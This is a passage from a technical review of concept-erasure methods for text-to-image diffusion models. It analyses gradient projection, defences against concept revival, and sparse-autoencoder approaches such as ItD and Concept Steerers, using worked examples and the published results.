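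Limiting the distance helped, but when the target was a style, it protected objects better than other styles. After erasing the style "Abstractionism", Lee and colleagues found more damage to styles whose text embeddings were closer to that of "Abstractionism". They therefore ask a language model for concepts related to the target, keep those with similar embeddings, and project the gradients for the key and value matrices to remove any component in the span of these embeddings.

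The common part that raw embeddings share does no harm here. The span of the related concepts includes it, so the projection also protects the layers' response to what all prompts have in common. However, the projection weakens the effect on the target. If the target's embedding lies 20 degrees from the protected span, about 34% of its length remains outside the span, and a given step changes the target's key by only about 12% (0.34 squared) of what it would without projection. Protecting more neighbours therefore slows the erasure, and if the target lay entirely within the span, changing these matrices could not erase it.

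Gradient projection best preserved concepts of the same kind as the target, for both styles and objects. When the targets were objects, it preserved styles slightly less well than either updating only the weights that matter most for the erasure or merging models that had each erased one concept. Combining the projection with these alternatives improved the results further. The advantage over plain Concept Ablation was small after one erasure request and grew with each additional request.

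The ranking was different on SDXL, a larger successor of v1.4. When Lee and colleagues used ESD to erase celebrities from it, merging did better than gradient projection, and combining the two did better than either alone.

### Keeping an erased concept from coming back

An erased concept can return when someone later fine-tunes the model, even on unrelated pictures. In a further experiment, Lee and colleagues blended the original model's weights with those of the erased model in varying proportions. A classifier recognised the target concept in nearly all images over most of the range, then abruptly in none once the erased model's share passed a threshold. This suggests that a small shift back towards the original weights may be enough to restore the concept in a model just past the threshold.

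Aladawi, Alam and Karray (2026), in *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, try to prevent such revivals by further training a v1.4 model from which the concept has already been erased. They choose retained concepts that look like the target, record the denoiser's activations for them, and find the leading directions of these activations in each layer. They then train for 100 more steps, which takes about six minutes, removing the gradients' components along those directions.

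Aladawi and colleagues tested the defence by fine-tuning the models on sets of images at increasing semantic distance from the target. After erasure with one variant of ESD, fine-tuning brought back Van Gogh's style, which a classifier recognised in up to 71.4% of images. With the defence, the peak was 28.6%. They count this as no revival, but it is only just below their 30% cutoff. For golf balls, the defence delayed the revival but did not prevent it. It made no difference where UCE had failed to erase golf balls.

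Aladawi and colleagues attribute these results to the projection blocking the directions through which later fine-tuning would restore the concept. This explanation is doubtful because their algorithm applies the projection only during the 100 extra steps. Later fine-tuning uses ordinary gradients, which can move the weights in any direction. For models erased with ESD, the extra steps also continue the erasure, so later fine-tuning may simply have more to undo. Running the same 100 steps without the projection would show how much of the benefit comes from the projection.

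## Learning sparse features of the text encoder and choosing those of a concept

SAFER and CE-SDWV remove the same few directions from every token embedding, whereas a sparse autoencoder (SAE) describes each vector with a few features from a large dictionary. *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing* (Tian, Nan and colleagues, 2025) trains an SAE on CLIP's text encoder for a method called Interpret-then-Deactivate (ItD), which looks for features that belong only to the target concept. *Concept Steerers* (Kim and Ghadiyaram, 2025) trains a similar network but uses all of a concept's features together. *SAeUron* (Cywiński and Deja, 2025) trains on the denoiser's activations instead. The figures for ItD and Concept Steerers come from their own papers and are for Stable Diffusion v1.4.

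### More directions than dimensions

A 768-dimensional space can have at most 768 directions at right angles to one another. The text encoder has to represent far more painters, actors and objects than that, so some of their directions must overlap.

Suppose three concepts lie in a plane, with "dog" along (1, 0), "cat" along (0.5, 0.87) and "horse" along (−0.5, 0.87). A plane has at most two mutually orthogonal directions, so no SVD basis can have one for each animal. Projecting out "cat" changes the dog vector (2, 0) to (1.5, −0.87), which is shorter and points in a different direction.

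A dictionary can contain all three directions and describe (2, 0) as two units of "dog" and no other feature. Setting the activation of "cat" to zero then leaves this vector unchanged, because that activation was already zero, even though the directions for "cat" and "dog" are only 60 degrees apart. The dictionary separates the two concepts by selecting the few features present in each vector, which a fixed projection does not do.

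The description is unique only because it is sparse. In this plane "cat" equals "dog" plus "horse", so a vector containing equal parts dog and horse is identical to a cat vector, and its sparsest description is "cat". The method therefore relies on each token containing only a few concepts. It also helps that the real space has 768 dimensions instead of two. Two random directions in it usually lie within four degrees of a right angle, so very many directions can fit with little overlap between any two.

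### How the autoencoder learns its dictionary

Both methods use a k-sparse autoencoder. For a token vector e, it computes

z = TopK(W_enc(e − b))
ê = W_dec z + b

Each row of W_enc gives one feature a score. TopK keeps the K highest scores and sets the others to zero, and the resulting values are the activations in z. Each column of W_dec is a feature's direction, and the reconstruction ê is the vector b plus the K active directions, each multiplied by its activation. Kim and Ghadiyaram also set negative scores to zero and add a second offset inside the encoder.

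In the plane, if the encoder takes the dot product of its input with each direction, the dog vector (2, 0) scores 2 for "dog", 1 for "cat" and −1 for "horse". With K = 1, only "dog" remains. *Rethinking Representativeness and Diversity in Dynamic Data Selection* (2026) ties the encoder and decoder matrices in this way for an SAE on CLIP's image embeddings. ItD learns the two matrices separately, so a feature's score can depend on something other than similarity to its own direction.

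The vector b may be useful for erasure because it can represent the part that the vectors share, which can dominate an SVD without centring, and leave the features to represent how the vectors differ. The loss doesn't guarantee this, though, because a feature that is active on every token could represent the shared part instead.

During training, an optimiser adjusts both matrices and b to reduce

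L = ‖e − ê‖² + α L_aux

Without the second term, many features would stop learning. Only the K features that pass TopK receive a gradient, so a feature that never ranks high enough never changes. Kim and Ghadiyaram collect these dead features, take the 256 with the highest scores at each step, and use them to reconstruct what the active features missed. If r = e − ê is the remaining error and r̂ is its reconstruction from the dead features, then

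L_aux = ‖r − r̂‖²

This moves dead features towards parts of the data that the dictionary doesn't yet cover. Tian and colleagues also use 256 features and the same weight, α = 1/32, but describe the term as a reconstruction from the largest activations overall. Taken literally, that would mostly train features already in use, so they probably also mean the dead ones.

### What ItD learns from

Tian and colleagues train the SAE on individual token vectors of 768 numbers, taken after one of the text encoder's twelve transformer blocks. A text with H tokens supplies H training examples. Training uses no images and no labels for the target concept.

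For celebrities and artistic styles, Tian and colleagues put 200 celebrity names into 100 templates each and 200 artist names into 35 templates each. They added the 30,000 captions of COCO-30K, a subset of MS-COCO, for a total of 57,000 texts. Including the names on purpose makes sense because ordinary SAE training uses unstructured web text and leaves it to chance whether the features one cares about turn up, as the forum post *domain specific saes* points out for language models. But the 200 celebrities include both the people ItD erases and those on whom they test retention, so these tests don't measure how well the dictionary handles an unfamiliar name.

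The paper describes the training set for nudity in two ways. In the section on explicit content, Tian and colleagues mention only the COCO-30K captions. In their general setup and the appendix, they add 10,000 prompts that scored above 0.8 for unsafe content, taken from DiffusionDB, a collection of real users' prompts. Training took 56 minutes for the 57,000 texts about celebrities and styles, and 40 minutes for nudity. At the same speed, 40 minutes would cover about 40,000 texts, so the second description is almost certainly right. The added prompts matter because captions of everyday photographs contain little nudity from which to learn features.

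The dictionary has 2¹⁹ = 524,288 features, and K is 64. This gives about 683 features per dimension, whereas *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models* (2026) gives the usual range as 2 to over 100. The two matrices together contain about 805 million numbers, nearly as many as the denoiser has.

The training data look small next to the number of features. Tian and colleagues report that 50 prompts supply about 1,000 examples, or 20 per prompt, so 57,000 texts supply about 1.1 million, or roughly two vectors per feature in one pass through the data. Each vector activates 64 features, so the average feature is active about 140 times per pass. But many of those vectors must be copies, because the encoder's causal mask means that the words before the name in "A portrait of ⟨name⟩" have the same vectors for every celebrity.

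A full prompt has 77 tokens, so twenty examples per prompt also suggests that training left out most of the padding. The program runs the SAE on all 77 tokens when it generates an image, so the SAE may have to detect the target concept in padding vectors, which were rare in its training data.

### Which block of the encoder to use

Tian and colleagues use the output of the ninth of the text encoder's twelve blocks. They call it the eighth, but the code numbers it 8 counting from zero. The last three blocks turn the edited vectors into the text embedding that the denoiser receives.

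They chose this block by experiment. In their example images, when the target was nudity, edits after blocks 2 to 4 sometimes left exposed chests. Edits after blocks 6 to 10 removed a celebrity but kept the rest of the request, such as an oil painting or an official photo. The same range worked less well for styles, where the edited model produced photos of people although the original images contained none.

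Kim and Ghadiyaram chose the tenth block for nudity. With their method, 0.36% of I2P prompts produced nudity at that block, 0.45% at the eighth and 3.85% at the fourth. The tenth block also did best for violence, with 43.73% of adversarial prompts producing it. The eighth block, which did almost as well as the tenth for nudity, left 83.86%, so a block that works well for one concept can work poorly for another.

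### From a concept's name to a set of features

There are more than half a million features, too many for people to inspect and label individually. *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts* describes the usual substitute of collecting texts or images that activate a feature and asking a language model what they have in common. ItD doesn't use labels. It only requires identifying which features respond to the target concept and which respond to retained concepts.

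A concept's name may have several tokens, such as "Bill" and "Clinton". The program runs each token vector through the SAE and gives each feature ρ the highest activation it reaches on any of them:

s_ρ = max(s_ρ on token 1, …, s_ρ on token H)

It then keeps the K_sel features with the highest values. Tian and colleagues don't say what K_sel is.

Suppose that K_sel is 3 and that the features reach these activations:

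| Feature | On "Bill" | On "Clinton" | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.4 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 5 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| 7 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 9 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The target's set is {2, 5, 9}. Taking the maximum includes feature 9 even though it is absent from "Bill". An average would favour features that are moderately active on every token, many of which would have little to do with the person.

Next, the program repeats this for every retained concept and subtracts the resulting sets from the target's set. If the only retained concept has the set {5, 11, 14}, the program erases

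{2, 5, 9} \ {5, 11, 14} = {2, 9}

Feature 5 might represent "man" or "politician", which is also needed to encode other people's names. In ItD's lists, Bill Clinton is a target, while Bill Murray and Bill Nye are retained. If the same words come before all three names, the causal mask makes the vector for "Bill" and its feature activations identical in each. A feature that represents only the first name is therefore likely to be excluded, leaving the features that appear on "Clinton".

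To erase several targets, the program subtracts the retained sets from each target's set and takes the union of the results. If a second target has the set {2, 6, 11}, it contributes {2, 6}, so the program erases {2, 6, 9} in total. Adding a target requires no further training if the dictionary has suitable features for it.

### When nothing is left to erase

Each additional retained concept can only shrink the erased set. In the example with one target, a second retained concept with the set {2, 8, 14} leaves only feature 9 to erase. A third with {3, 9, 11} leaves no features to erase, so the edit does not change the target, even though each retained concept shared only one feature with it.

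This constraint matters at ItD's scale. To erase celebrities, Tian and colleagues use 100 other celebrities and 1,000 COCO captions as retained concepts, 1,100 in all. If each retained concept independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of having a given target feature in its set, the probability that the feature remains after all the subtractions is 0.999¹¹⁰⁰, or about 33%. If the chance is 1 in 100, the feature almost never remains. The method therefore needs features that are extremely specific to one person. This is easier for names than for nudity, which shares skin, bodies and poses with many harmless captions.

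A larger K_sel doesn't necessarily help. It adds features to the target's set but also enlarges every retained set. The added target features have lower activations, so erasing them has less effect on the image.

The formula also doesn't match the stated rule. Tian and colleagues say they exclude from erasure every feature that retained concepts can activate, and conclude that the edit has no influence on those concepts. But the formula subtracts only each retained concept's top K_sel features. In the example, feature 9 could be the retained concept's fourth strongest feature, and the program would still erase it. Subtracting every active feature would protect retained concepts better but leave even fewer features to erase.

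The selection uses only the tokens of the concept's name, not the padding after it. The program can remove a celebrity from the padding only if the same features represent the celebrity there. This seems to hold well enough, since a celebrity detector recognised none of the 50 targets in ItD's images.

A graded comparison would avoid the all-or-nothing rule. *PEAK* (2026) compares the activations of denoiser features on prompts with and without the target, by their strength and how often they occur across denoising steps. A feature that responds strongly to the target can then stay selected even if one retained prompt also activates it.

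### How Concept Steerers chooses a direction

Kim and Ghadiyaram don't select features. They write a prompt for the concept, which for nudity is a list of nine words and phrases such as "naked" and "topless". The program runs this prompt through the text encoder and the SAE, decodes the activations and adds the result to the user's prompt with a negative weight:

x_steered = x + W_dec(λ z_C)

Here x is the user's prompt at the chosen block, z_C contains the activations for the concept prompt, and λ is −0.5 on I2P. A positive λ strengthens the concept instead.

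The added term doesn't depend on x, unlike the change a projection makes, so the program shifts every user's prompt by the same amount, whether or not it contains nudity. It also applies the shift position by position, so the features the SAE extracts at the third token of the concept prompt change the third token of the user's prompt, whatever word is there. Most positions hold padding in both prompts, so the mismatch mainly affects the words at the beginning.

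The method has no neutral prompt, but it makes an implicit comparison. If the SAE reconstructed the concept prompt's embedding perfectly, W_dec z_C would equal x_C − b. If b were also close to the average embedding, the direction would be close to the concept prompt's embedding minus that average, much like the difference of means in the earlier worked example. But the direction would come from a single prompt, so it would also include anything else the nine phrases have in common, such as the presence of a person.

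Kim and Ghadiyaram argue that this linear account doesn't explain why the method works. They tried subtracting the concept prompt's embedding directly, with and without a correction for b. In their example images from the P4D attack set, the nudity remained or the picture got worse. But the comparison is hard to interpret because they leave out TopK when steering. The SAE learned to reconstruct vectors from 32 features, whereas without TopK every feature with a positive score contributes, so the decoded vector may be considerably longer than x_C − b. Their full method could therefore do better at the same λ simply because it applies a stronger shift. Choosing the best λ separately for each version would settle this.

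Leaving out TopK also removes the sparsity that separated "dog" from "cat" in the plane. Keeping only the features that distinguish the concept could remedy this. In *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues do this for language models by amplifying the features that best separate positive from negative samples, and report that it raises steering success rates by 4 to 16%.

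### One concept, many features

An SAE can split one concept across several features. In a language model, for example, a larger dictionary may have separate features for algebra and geometry where a smaller one has a single feature for mathematics. In the text encoder, nudity might split into features for classical paintings, bathing and erotic photographs. ItD selects its nudity features using the words "nudity", "naked", "erotic" and "sexual". A feature that responds to people bathing may not rank high for any of these words, in which case the program would not change it. This would mainly affect implicit prompts.

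*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (2025) found that SAE features in the language model Gemma-2-2B typically responded to only a small subset of a concept's inputs, so its erasure experiments excluded features that were active too rarely. ItD doesn't check how often a feature is active, since it takes the feature's highest activation on the concept's name. Running the SAE on many sentences about the concept, much as CE-SDWV applies SVD to a vocabulary for the concept, would reveal features that the name alone doesn't activate.

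How often one feature is enough seems to depend on the type of SAE. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) tested 15 concepts in image and text embeddings. With SAEs that use ReLU, which only sets negative scores to zero, 13 of the 15 were easiest to identify with a combination of features. Across both types of SAE, a single TopK feature gave the best result for 12 of the 15. This is encouraging for ItD, which uses TopK, but the test measures identification rather than erasure. A feature can identify a concept well even if it misses a fifth of the relevant inputs, but an erasure that misses that many has largely failed.

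The effect of dictionary size also differs between the methods. Tian and colleagues tried sizes from 2¹⁵ to 2¹⁹. They found that in smaller dictionaries each feature was active on more tokens, and the SAE was worse at distinguishing targets from retained concepts. In the Gemma-2-2B study, features for different concepts overlapped less with 65,000 features than with 16,000. Kim and Ghadiyaram found no such benefit from a larger dictionary. Their smallest, with 3,072 features, left nudity in 0.36% of I2P images, and their largest, with 49,152, left it in 0.53%, a difference of about eight images.

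These results are compatible. Concept Steerers adds up all the features of a concept prompt, so it makes little difference whether nudity is one feature or ten. ItD has to find features that no retained concept depends on. Finer features make that easier, but they also increase the number it has to find.

Features with little overlap can still split one concept between them. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) compared the 16 images that most activated each of about 12,000 features in a vision-language model. Only about 0.02% of feature pairs had any image in common. The paper takes this as evidence that the features represent different concepts, but two features that each cover half of one concept would also have no images in common. The comparison also leaves out weak activations, which an edit like ItD's changes too.

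A feature may also respond reliably to a concept even though adjusting it doesn't change the output. *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) therefore prunes features that lack either an interpretable meaning or a usable effect. ItD ranks features by activation alone. Generating a few images with each candidate feature switched off would test its influence more directly, and would take little compute for a single concept.

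### Absorption and repeated training

Absorption is a less visible problem, in which a specific feature also represents the content of a general one, and the general one stays inactive. Sparse training is likely to encourage it. Suppose the vector for "Monet" contains a part p for painters in general and a part m for Monet. Representing them with two separate features would use two of the K places. If the direction of the Monet feature becomes p + m, it needs only one place, which leaves the other for a feature that reduces the remaining error. The painter feature is then inactive on "Monet", although it is active on the names of other painters.

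ItD's subtraction can't detect this absorption, because Monet's set would contain the Monet feature, Van Gogh's set would contain the painter feature, and the two sets would share nothing. Erasing the Monet feature would also remove p, so a prompt for a cathedral by Monet might produce a photograph instead of a painting in another style. For a broad target such as nudity, absorption would instead cause too little to be erased. If a feature for bathing scenes absorbed the nudity in them, the general nudity feature would be inactive on those prompts, and switching it off would change nothing. Comparing the directions of features, as well as which ones are active, might reveal such cases.

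The dictionary may also depend on the training run, because training starts from random weights and different dictionaries can reconstruct the same vectors about equally well. One run might produce a single feature for nudity, while another splits it into three or merges part of it with "bathing". Feature numbers don't correspond between SAEs, so features have to be selected again after every retraining, and the number of usable ones could drop from two to none.

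Neither Tian and colleagues nor Kim and Ghadiyaram report tests for absorption or compare several training runs, and the erasure tables in the Gemma-2-2B study also come from a single run. Training ten SAEs for ItD, at 56 minutes each, would take less than ten hours on one graphics card. The variation in erasure and collateral damage between them would show how much of a published result depends on the particular SAE.

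## Switching features off, and deciding when to do so

Once ItD has chosen the features that belong only to the target concept, it changes their activations only in prompts that a test flags as containing a target. Concept Steerers has no such test and shifts every prompt. The results below come from the methods' own papers and are for Stable Diffusion v1.4 unless stated otherwise.

### Scaling the activations

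ItD takes each token vector e after the ninth block of the text encoder and computes its activations s. It then multiplies the selected ones by a factor λ and decodes the result:

ŝ_ρ = λ s_ρ if feature ρ is in the erased set, otherwise s_ρ
ê = W_dec ŝ + b

A factor of 0 would switch the features off, but Tian and colleagues use negative factors. A factor of −2, for example, turns an activation of 4 into −8. In their example images, −2 was enough for celebrities and artists, while nudity needed −4. The negative factors probably compensate for parts of the concept carried by features outside the erased set.

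Reversing a feature may also introduce the opposite concept. When Kim and Ghadiyaram steered away from "minimalist", the picture became maximalist instead of losing any recognisable style. It is less clear what reversing a feature for a celebrity would produce, since a person has no obvious opposite.

### Reconstruction error

An SAE never reproduces its input exactly. If r is the reconstruction error before any scaling, then e = W_dec s + b + r. Let a be the erased features' contribution to e, which is the sum of their directions, each multiplied by its activation. Decoding the scaled activations, as ItD does, gives

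ê = e − r − (1 − λ)a

One could instead subtract only the change in the selected features from the original vector:

e′ = e − (1 − λ)a

If none of the erased features is active, a is zero, so the second formula returns e exactly, while the first returns e − r. Decoding the whole vector therefore changes every prompt's embedding, even if the prompt is unrelated to the target.

In the plane from the previous section, "dog" lies along (1, 0) and the target is "cat". With one active feature, the SAE encodes the token (2, 0.1) as two units of "dog" and reconstructs it as (2, 0). Decoding loses the 0.1, which may represent the dog's breed or posture. Subtraction leaves (2, 0.1) unchanged because "cat" is inactive.

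Concept Steerers also preserves this residual, because it adds a term to the user's prompt and never replaces the prompt with a reconstruction.

### How the gate recognises a target

Tian and colleagues deal with the reconstruction error by adding a gate that compares ‖e − ê‖² with a threshold for each prompt. If the gate detects no target, the original e continues through the encoder. Otherwise, ê replaces it.

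The paper's formula for the gate is ambiguous. The gate returns 1 when the error is below the threshold, and the paper describes it as a classifier that identifies whether e contains a target. This suggests that a low error marks a target, but that can't be right if the program measures the error after scaling the features.

Other details in the paper show that Tian and colleagues measure the error after scaling. They define ê as the vector decoded from the scaled activations and find that the gate's accuracy depends on λ. An error measured before scaling wouldn't depend on λ. It also couldn't separate the erased celebrities from the retained ones, because the SAE learned both groups of names in the same templates and should reconstruct them about equally well. The formula therefore works only if 1 means that the prompt contains no targets.

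From the expression for ê, the error after scaling is

‖e − ê‖² = ‖r + (1 − λ)a‖²

For a prompt without the erased features, this is just ‖r‖². For a target, the second term grows quickly as λ becomes more negative. Suppose that ‖r‖² is 0.5 for names the SAE saw in training and 6 for an unfamiliar kind of prompt, that ‖a‖² is 4 for a target, and that r and a are at right angles. The errors are then:

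| Factor λ | Retained name | Unfamiliar prompt | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no change) | 0.5 | 6 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 6 | 4.5 |
| −2 | 0.5 | 6 | 36.5 |

With λ = 0, a threshold can separate the target from the retained name but not from the unfamiliar prompt. With λ = −2, a threshold of 20 separates the target from both.

Tian and colleagues' measurements follow this pattern. The gate worked well on retained celebrities, artists and COCO captions once λ was below −1, but λ had to be below −2 for the gate to pass as normal more than 95% of 10,000 DiffusionDB prompts that the SAE had not seen in training. They set the threshold so that the gate caught every target prompt, so the test measures only the rate of false alarms.

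The reconstruction error is also an indirect way to detect a target. The program has already identified the features it would erase, so it could compare ‖a‖² with a threshold. In the example, the unfamiliar prompt would score 0 instead of 6, and λ would no longer affect the test.

### Erasing 50 celebrities or 100 artists at once

For the celebrity test, Tian and colleagues erased 50 celebrities at once, then generated images of them and of 100 retained celebrities, using five templates and five random seeds. They then checked whether a celebrity detector recognised the people in the images. They also generated images for the unseen DiffusionDB prompts. For these, the FID appears to measure the distance from the unedited model's images, so a lower score means less change.

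| Method | Targets recognised | Retained celebrities recognised | FID on DiffusionDB prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited v1.4 | over 90% | 89.12% | – |
| ItD | 0.00% | 89.12% | 0.91 |
| CPE | 0.37% | 88.26% | 4.18 |
| MACE | 3.29% | 84.64% | 11.10 |
| Concept Ablation | 90.16% | 87.04% | 8.55 |

CPE, the closest competitor, also uses gates, but it trains a separate module for each target and inserts it into the cross-attention layers. ItD's running time doesn't depend on the number of targets. Its SAE takes about 0.2% of the time needed to generate an image.

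For retained celebrities and artists, ItD's Kernel Inception Distance (KID) was 0. KID resembles FID but is more reliable for small sets of images. The SAE's training data included all these names, though, so the DiffusionDB result is more impressive.

In a second test, Tian and colleagues erased 100 artists. The CLIP score for prompts naming those artists fell from 29.72 to 19.88, while the score for retained artists stayed at 29.02. The detector still recognised retained celebrities in 89.12% of images, compared with 10.79% for MACE. The FID on DiffusionDB prompts was 1.07. The lower CLIP score is weak evidence that ItD removes only the style, because the score also falls if the picture ignores the rest of the prompt.

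### Erasing nudity

On I2P, ItD reduced NudeNet's detections from 743 to 18, compared with 40 for CPE and 111 for MACE. Without armpits, bellies and feet, the counts are 13 for ItD and 14 for CPE, so most of the difference between these two methods comes from body parts that few people would call explicit. Ten of ItD's remaining detections are male genitalia, compared with seven for the unedited model. This increase may be chance or detector error because the counts are so small, but they show no sign that ItD removed this part of the concept.

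Everyday images also changed in this test. With ItD, the CLIP score on COCO captions fell from 31.02 to 30.42, although it had stayed at 31.02 when the targets were celebrities or artists. CPE's CLIP score was 31.19. ItD barely changed the FID, from 14.73 to 14.64.

### How much of the result is due to the gate

ItD's near-perfect scores for retained names are mostly due to the gate. When the gate doesn't flag a prompt, the denoiser receives the same embedding as before, so the same random seed gives the same picture. This would explain why the detector's accuracy is 89.12% in the unedited model and after both erasures. These scores show that the gate rarely flags retained names, but not that the edit would leave those names intact if applied.

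Tian and colleagues also credit the feature selection, but they report no test without the gate, which would be the way to check this. Three ungated versions would separate the possible sources of damage:

- Decoding every prompt with λ = 1 would show the damage from reconstruction error alone.
- Subtracting (1 − λ)a from every prompt would show the damage from features that the target shares with retained concepts.
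- Decoding every prompt with the negative λ would show the two effects together.

If the subtraction version kept accuracy on retained celebrities near 89%, the feature selection would explain much of the result, and the gate would mainly be compensating for a poor way of applying the edit. If accuracy fell sharply, ItD would be better described as a good name detector followed by a rather destructive edit.

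Erasing nudity lowered the CLIP score for everyday captions by 0.60. Captions the gate doesn't flag lose nothing, so the whole drop must come from flagged ones. If each of these lost about ten points, as the prompts for erased artists did, the gate would have flagged about 6% of the captions, and more if they lost less. A few of these false alarms would be understandable, since some captions may mention beaches, baths or bare skin.

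### When a prompt names a target and a retained concept

The prompt "Bill Clinton shaking hands with Bill Murray" names both a target, Clinton, and a retained person, Murray. The evaluations treat the gate's decision as applying to a whole prompt. If it does, the gate should flag this one, and the program then replaces every token vector in the prompt, including Murray's, with a decoded version.

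Murray's name also comes after Clinton's, so its vectors may have absorbed some of Clinton's features. The edit would reverse those features, which might change Murray's face too. If Murray came first, the causal mask would keep Clinton's features out of the vectors for Murray's name, but the padding vectors would still contain features of both men. Deciding separately for each token would protect Murray's name in the second prompt but wouldn't fix the padding vectors.

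The published tests can't measure how often this goes wrong, because each celebrity prompt names only one person. Some DiffusionDB prompts name several people; one example in the paper has Bernie Sanders meeting Eugene Debs. The DiffusionDB set may also contain some of the 50 targets, in which case the accuracy figure counts correct flags as errors. A simple and much more demanding test would use prompts that pair a target with a retained person and score the detection of each separately.

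A related problem could arise if the program also edits negative prompts. Entering a target's name there would produce an embedding with the target's features reversed. Guidance steers away from the negative prompt, so it would steer away from the reversed features and possibly towards the target. Tian and colleagues used negative prompts for celebrities, but only with general terms such as "blurry" and "bad hands", so their results don't show whether this happens.

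A narrower edit might help with prompts that mix a concept to be erased with others to be kept. *EraseSAE* (2026), which erases nudity and celebrities from text-to-video models, edits inside the denoiser and uses masks to confine the edit to regions where the concept is active. It can therefore edit one person and leave another elsewhere in the frame unchanged, which isn't possible with a gate that turns the edit on or off for the whole prompt.

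Suppression can also vary with each activation. A method tested on language models in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* estimates how likely an activation is to come from the target concept and suppresses it accordingly, whereas a fixed factor treats weak and strong activations alike. On a DeepSeek model, the graded method harmed text prediction less than the alternatives on all but one dataset and was still competitive at removing concepts. Nobody appears to have tried it on ItD's features, but it could spare a retained name that activates one of them only weakly.

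### Concept Steerers

Concept Steerers gives some idea of the drawbacks of applying an SAE edit to every prompt. It multiplies the decoded concept by a strength λ, so a λ of 0 changes nothing, whereas a value of 0 in ItD switches features off.

Kim and Ghadiyaram tried several strengths on I2P:

| Strength λ | Images with nudity |
|---|---|
| 0 | 17.8% |
| −0.1 | 2.59% |
| −0.2 | 1.23% |
| −0.3 | 0.87% |
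| −0.4 | 0.60% |
| −0.5 | 0.36% |

Even the weakest setting removes most of the nudity, and each further step removes a smaller additional amount. The main comparison used a setting of −0.5 and measured quality on images generated from 10,000 COCO captions.

| Method | I2P images with nudity | FID | CLIP score | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited v1.4 | 17.8% | 16.71 | 31.3 | 3.02 |
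| Negative prompt | 0.74% | 18.33 | 30.1 | – |
| SAFREE | 1.45% | 19.32 | 30.1 | 4.24 |
| TraSCE | 0.45% | 17.41 | 29.9 | 15.62 |
| Concept Steerers | 0.36% | 18.67 | 30.8 | 3.16 |

The most surprising result is that of the negative prompt, which needs no SAE or training. It left nudity in about 35 of the 4,703 images, compared with 17 for Concept Steerers. TraSCE, which refines negative prompting with gradients, left 21 but took five times as long. On these ordinary prompts, the main advantages of Concept Steerers are therefore its better CLIP score and its speed. Its lead over the plain negative prompt is much larger on adversarial prompts.

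The score of 0.36% may also be slightly optimistic, because Kim and Ghadiyaram trained the SAE on the I2P prompts and compared blocks, dictionary sizes and strengths on the same set. Training on these prompts probably matters less than choosing settings on them, since the SAE processes only the concept prompt at generation time, not the user's prompt.

The researchers conclude that the method doesn't reduce image quality, although the FID rises by almost two points. They cite a study in which 22 volunteers compared unedited and steered versions of 50 safe images. The volunteers preferred the steered image in 44.7% of cases and the unedited one in 44.9%, which is good evidence that steered images look about as attractive as unedited ones. But the volunteers judged only visual quality, so the study doesn't show whether steered images still match the prompt.

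Kim and Ghadiyaram trained another SAE on about 4,000 prompts covering 40 photographic styles, using the text encoder's eleventh block instead of the tenth. In their examples, it controls sepia tones, zoom and black-and-white photography. They also steered weather, lighting and colours in SDXL-Turbo, a faster relative of SDXL, with SAEs on both of its text encoders. They used a further SAE on the T5 text encoder of FLUX.1-dev, a newer model, to remove nudity from its pictures.

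These examples show that the approach works on more than one architecture, but there are no measurements for styles or for FLUX. Most of the style examples also add or adjust a property, and none tests whether a painter's style disappears. Strong settings sometimes changed unrelated details, such as the design of a bench when the concept was "winter".

### Gate or permanent projection

When a gate misses a target, the denoiser receives the original embedding with the concept at full strength. A projection applied to every prompt avoids this failure because it doesn't depend on a yes-or-no decision. If its subspace covers 80% of the squared length of a concept's vector, it removes that 80% however the prompt is worded, though the remaining 20% may still be enough for a recognisable picture. The gate's weakness should matter most for implicit prompts, but ItD's 18 detections on I2P suggest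 that its nudity gate catches nearly all of them.

A projection changes every harmless prompt a little, while a gate leaves most of them untouched but severely changes the few it flags by mistake. If the gate flags 5% of the DiffusionDB prompts, 500 out of 10,000 users may get a picture that is missing something they asked for, even if the average FID is low.

For broad concepts, the gate may also do little to reduce the average damage to other prompts. After erasing nudity, the CLIP score on everyday captions fell by 0.60 with ItD, by 0.54 with Tu and colleagues' projection and later optimisation, and by 0.5 with Concept Steerers. The three papers use different baselines, so the order means little, but ItD, the gated method, shows no clear advantage. Gating seems to work best for names, which are easy to recognise and rarely occur in other prompts.

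A gate is also easier to remove, because anyone who has the weights can delete the SAE block. Even if a developer has released a private denoiser only with ItD, the denoiser itself is unchanged, so a user can feed it embeddings from an ordinary public copy of CLIP. A projection folded into the denoiser's key and value matrices would still work after this change of encoder, but the gate can't be folded in because its decision isn't linear.

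*PEAK* makes this objection to SAE methods that leave the weights unchanged. It instead fine-tunes the denoiser, using an SAE on the denoiser's activations to suppress the target's features while keeping the other features close to their original values. In its own tests, I2P detections fell from 582 to 6 and the KID on MS-COCO was 0.0000, without a gate or an SAE at generation time. The CLIP score fell slightly, from 26.63 to 26.46, so a KID of zero doesn't mean every picture stayed the same. But the result suggests that an SAE can guide fairly precise erasure without a gate to protect ordinary prompts.

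Users of a hosted service can only type prompts, so they can't remove either kind of edit, and the operator can choose between the two based on which errors matter more. A gate suits a list of names if the operator can tolerate an occasional complete miss, while a projection may be safer if every prompt needs at least some suppression.

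## Keeping the concepts that share directions with the erased one

An edit that removes a direction from every prompt also shortens the embedding of any retained concept with a component along that direction. Suppose the erased concept and a retained concept have unit-length embeddings t and r, with cosine similarity s. Projecting out t turns r into r − s t, which has a squared length of 1 − s². The retained concept therefore loses a fraction s² of its squared length, or 36% if s is 0.6.

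To protect r, one can subtract from t its component along r and project out only the remainder, t − s r. The remainder is perpendicular to r, so the edit leaves r unchanged, but t keeps its component along r. For example, with r = (1, 0) and t = (0.6, 0.8), the edit removes the second coordinate and leaves t at (0.6, 0), with 36% of its original squared length.

It is also possible to subtract only half of the shared component:

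| Direction removed | Squared length r loses | Squared length t keeps |
|---|---|---|
| t | 36% | 0% |
| t − 0.3 r | 12% | 8% |
| t − 0.6 r | 0% | 36% |

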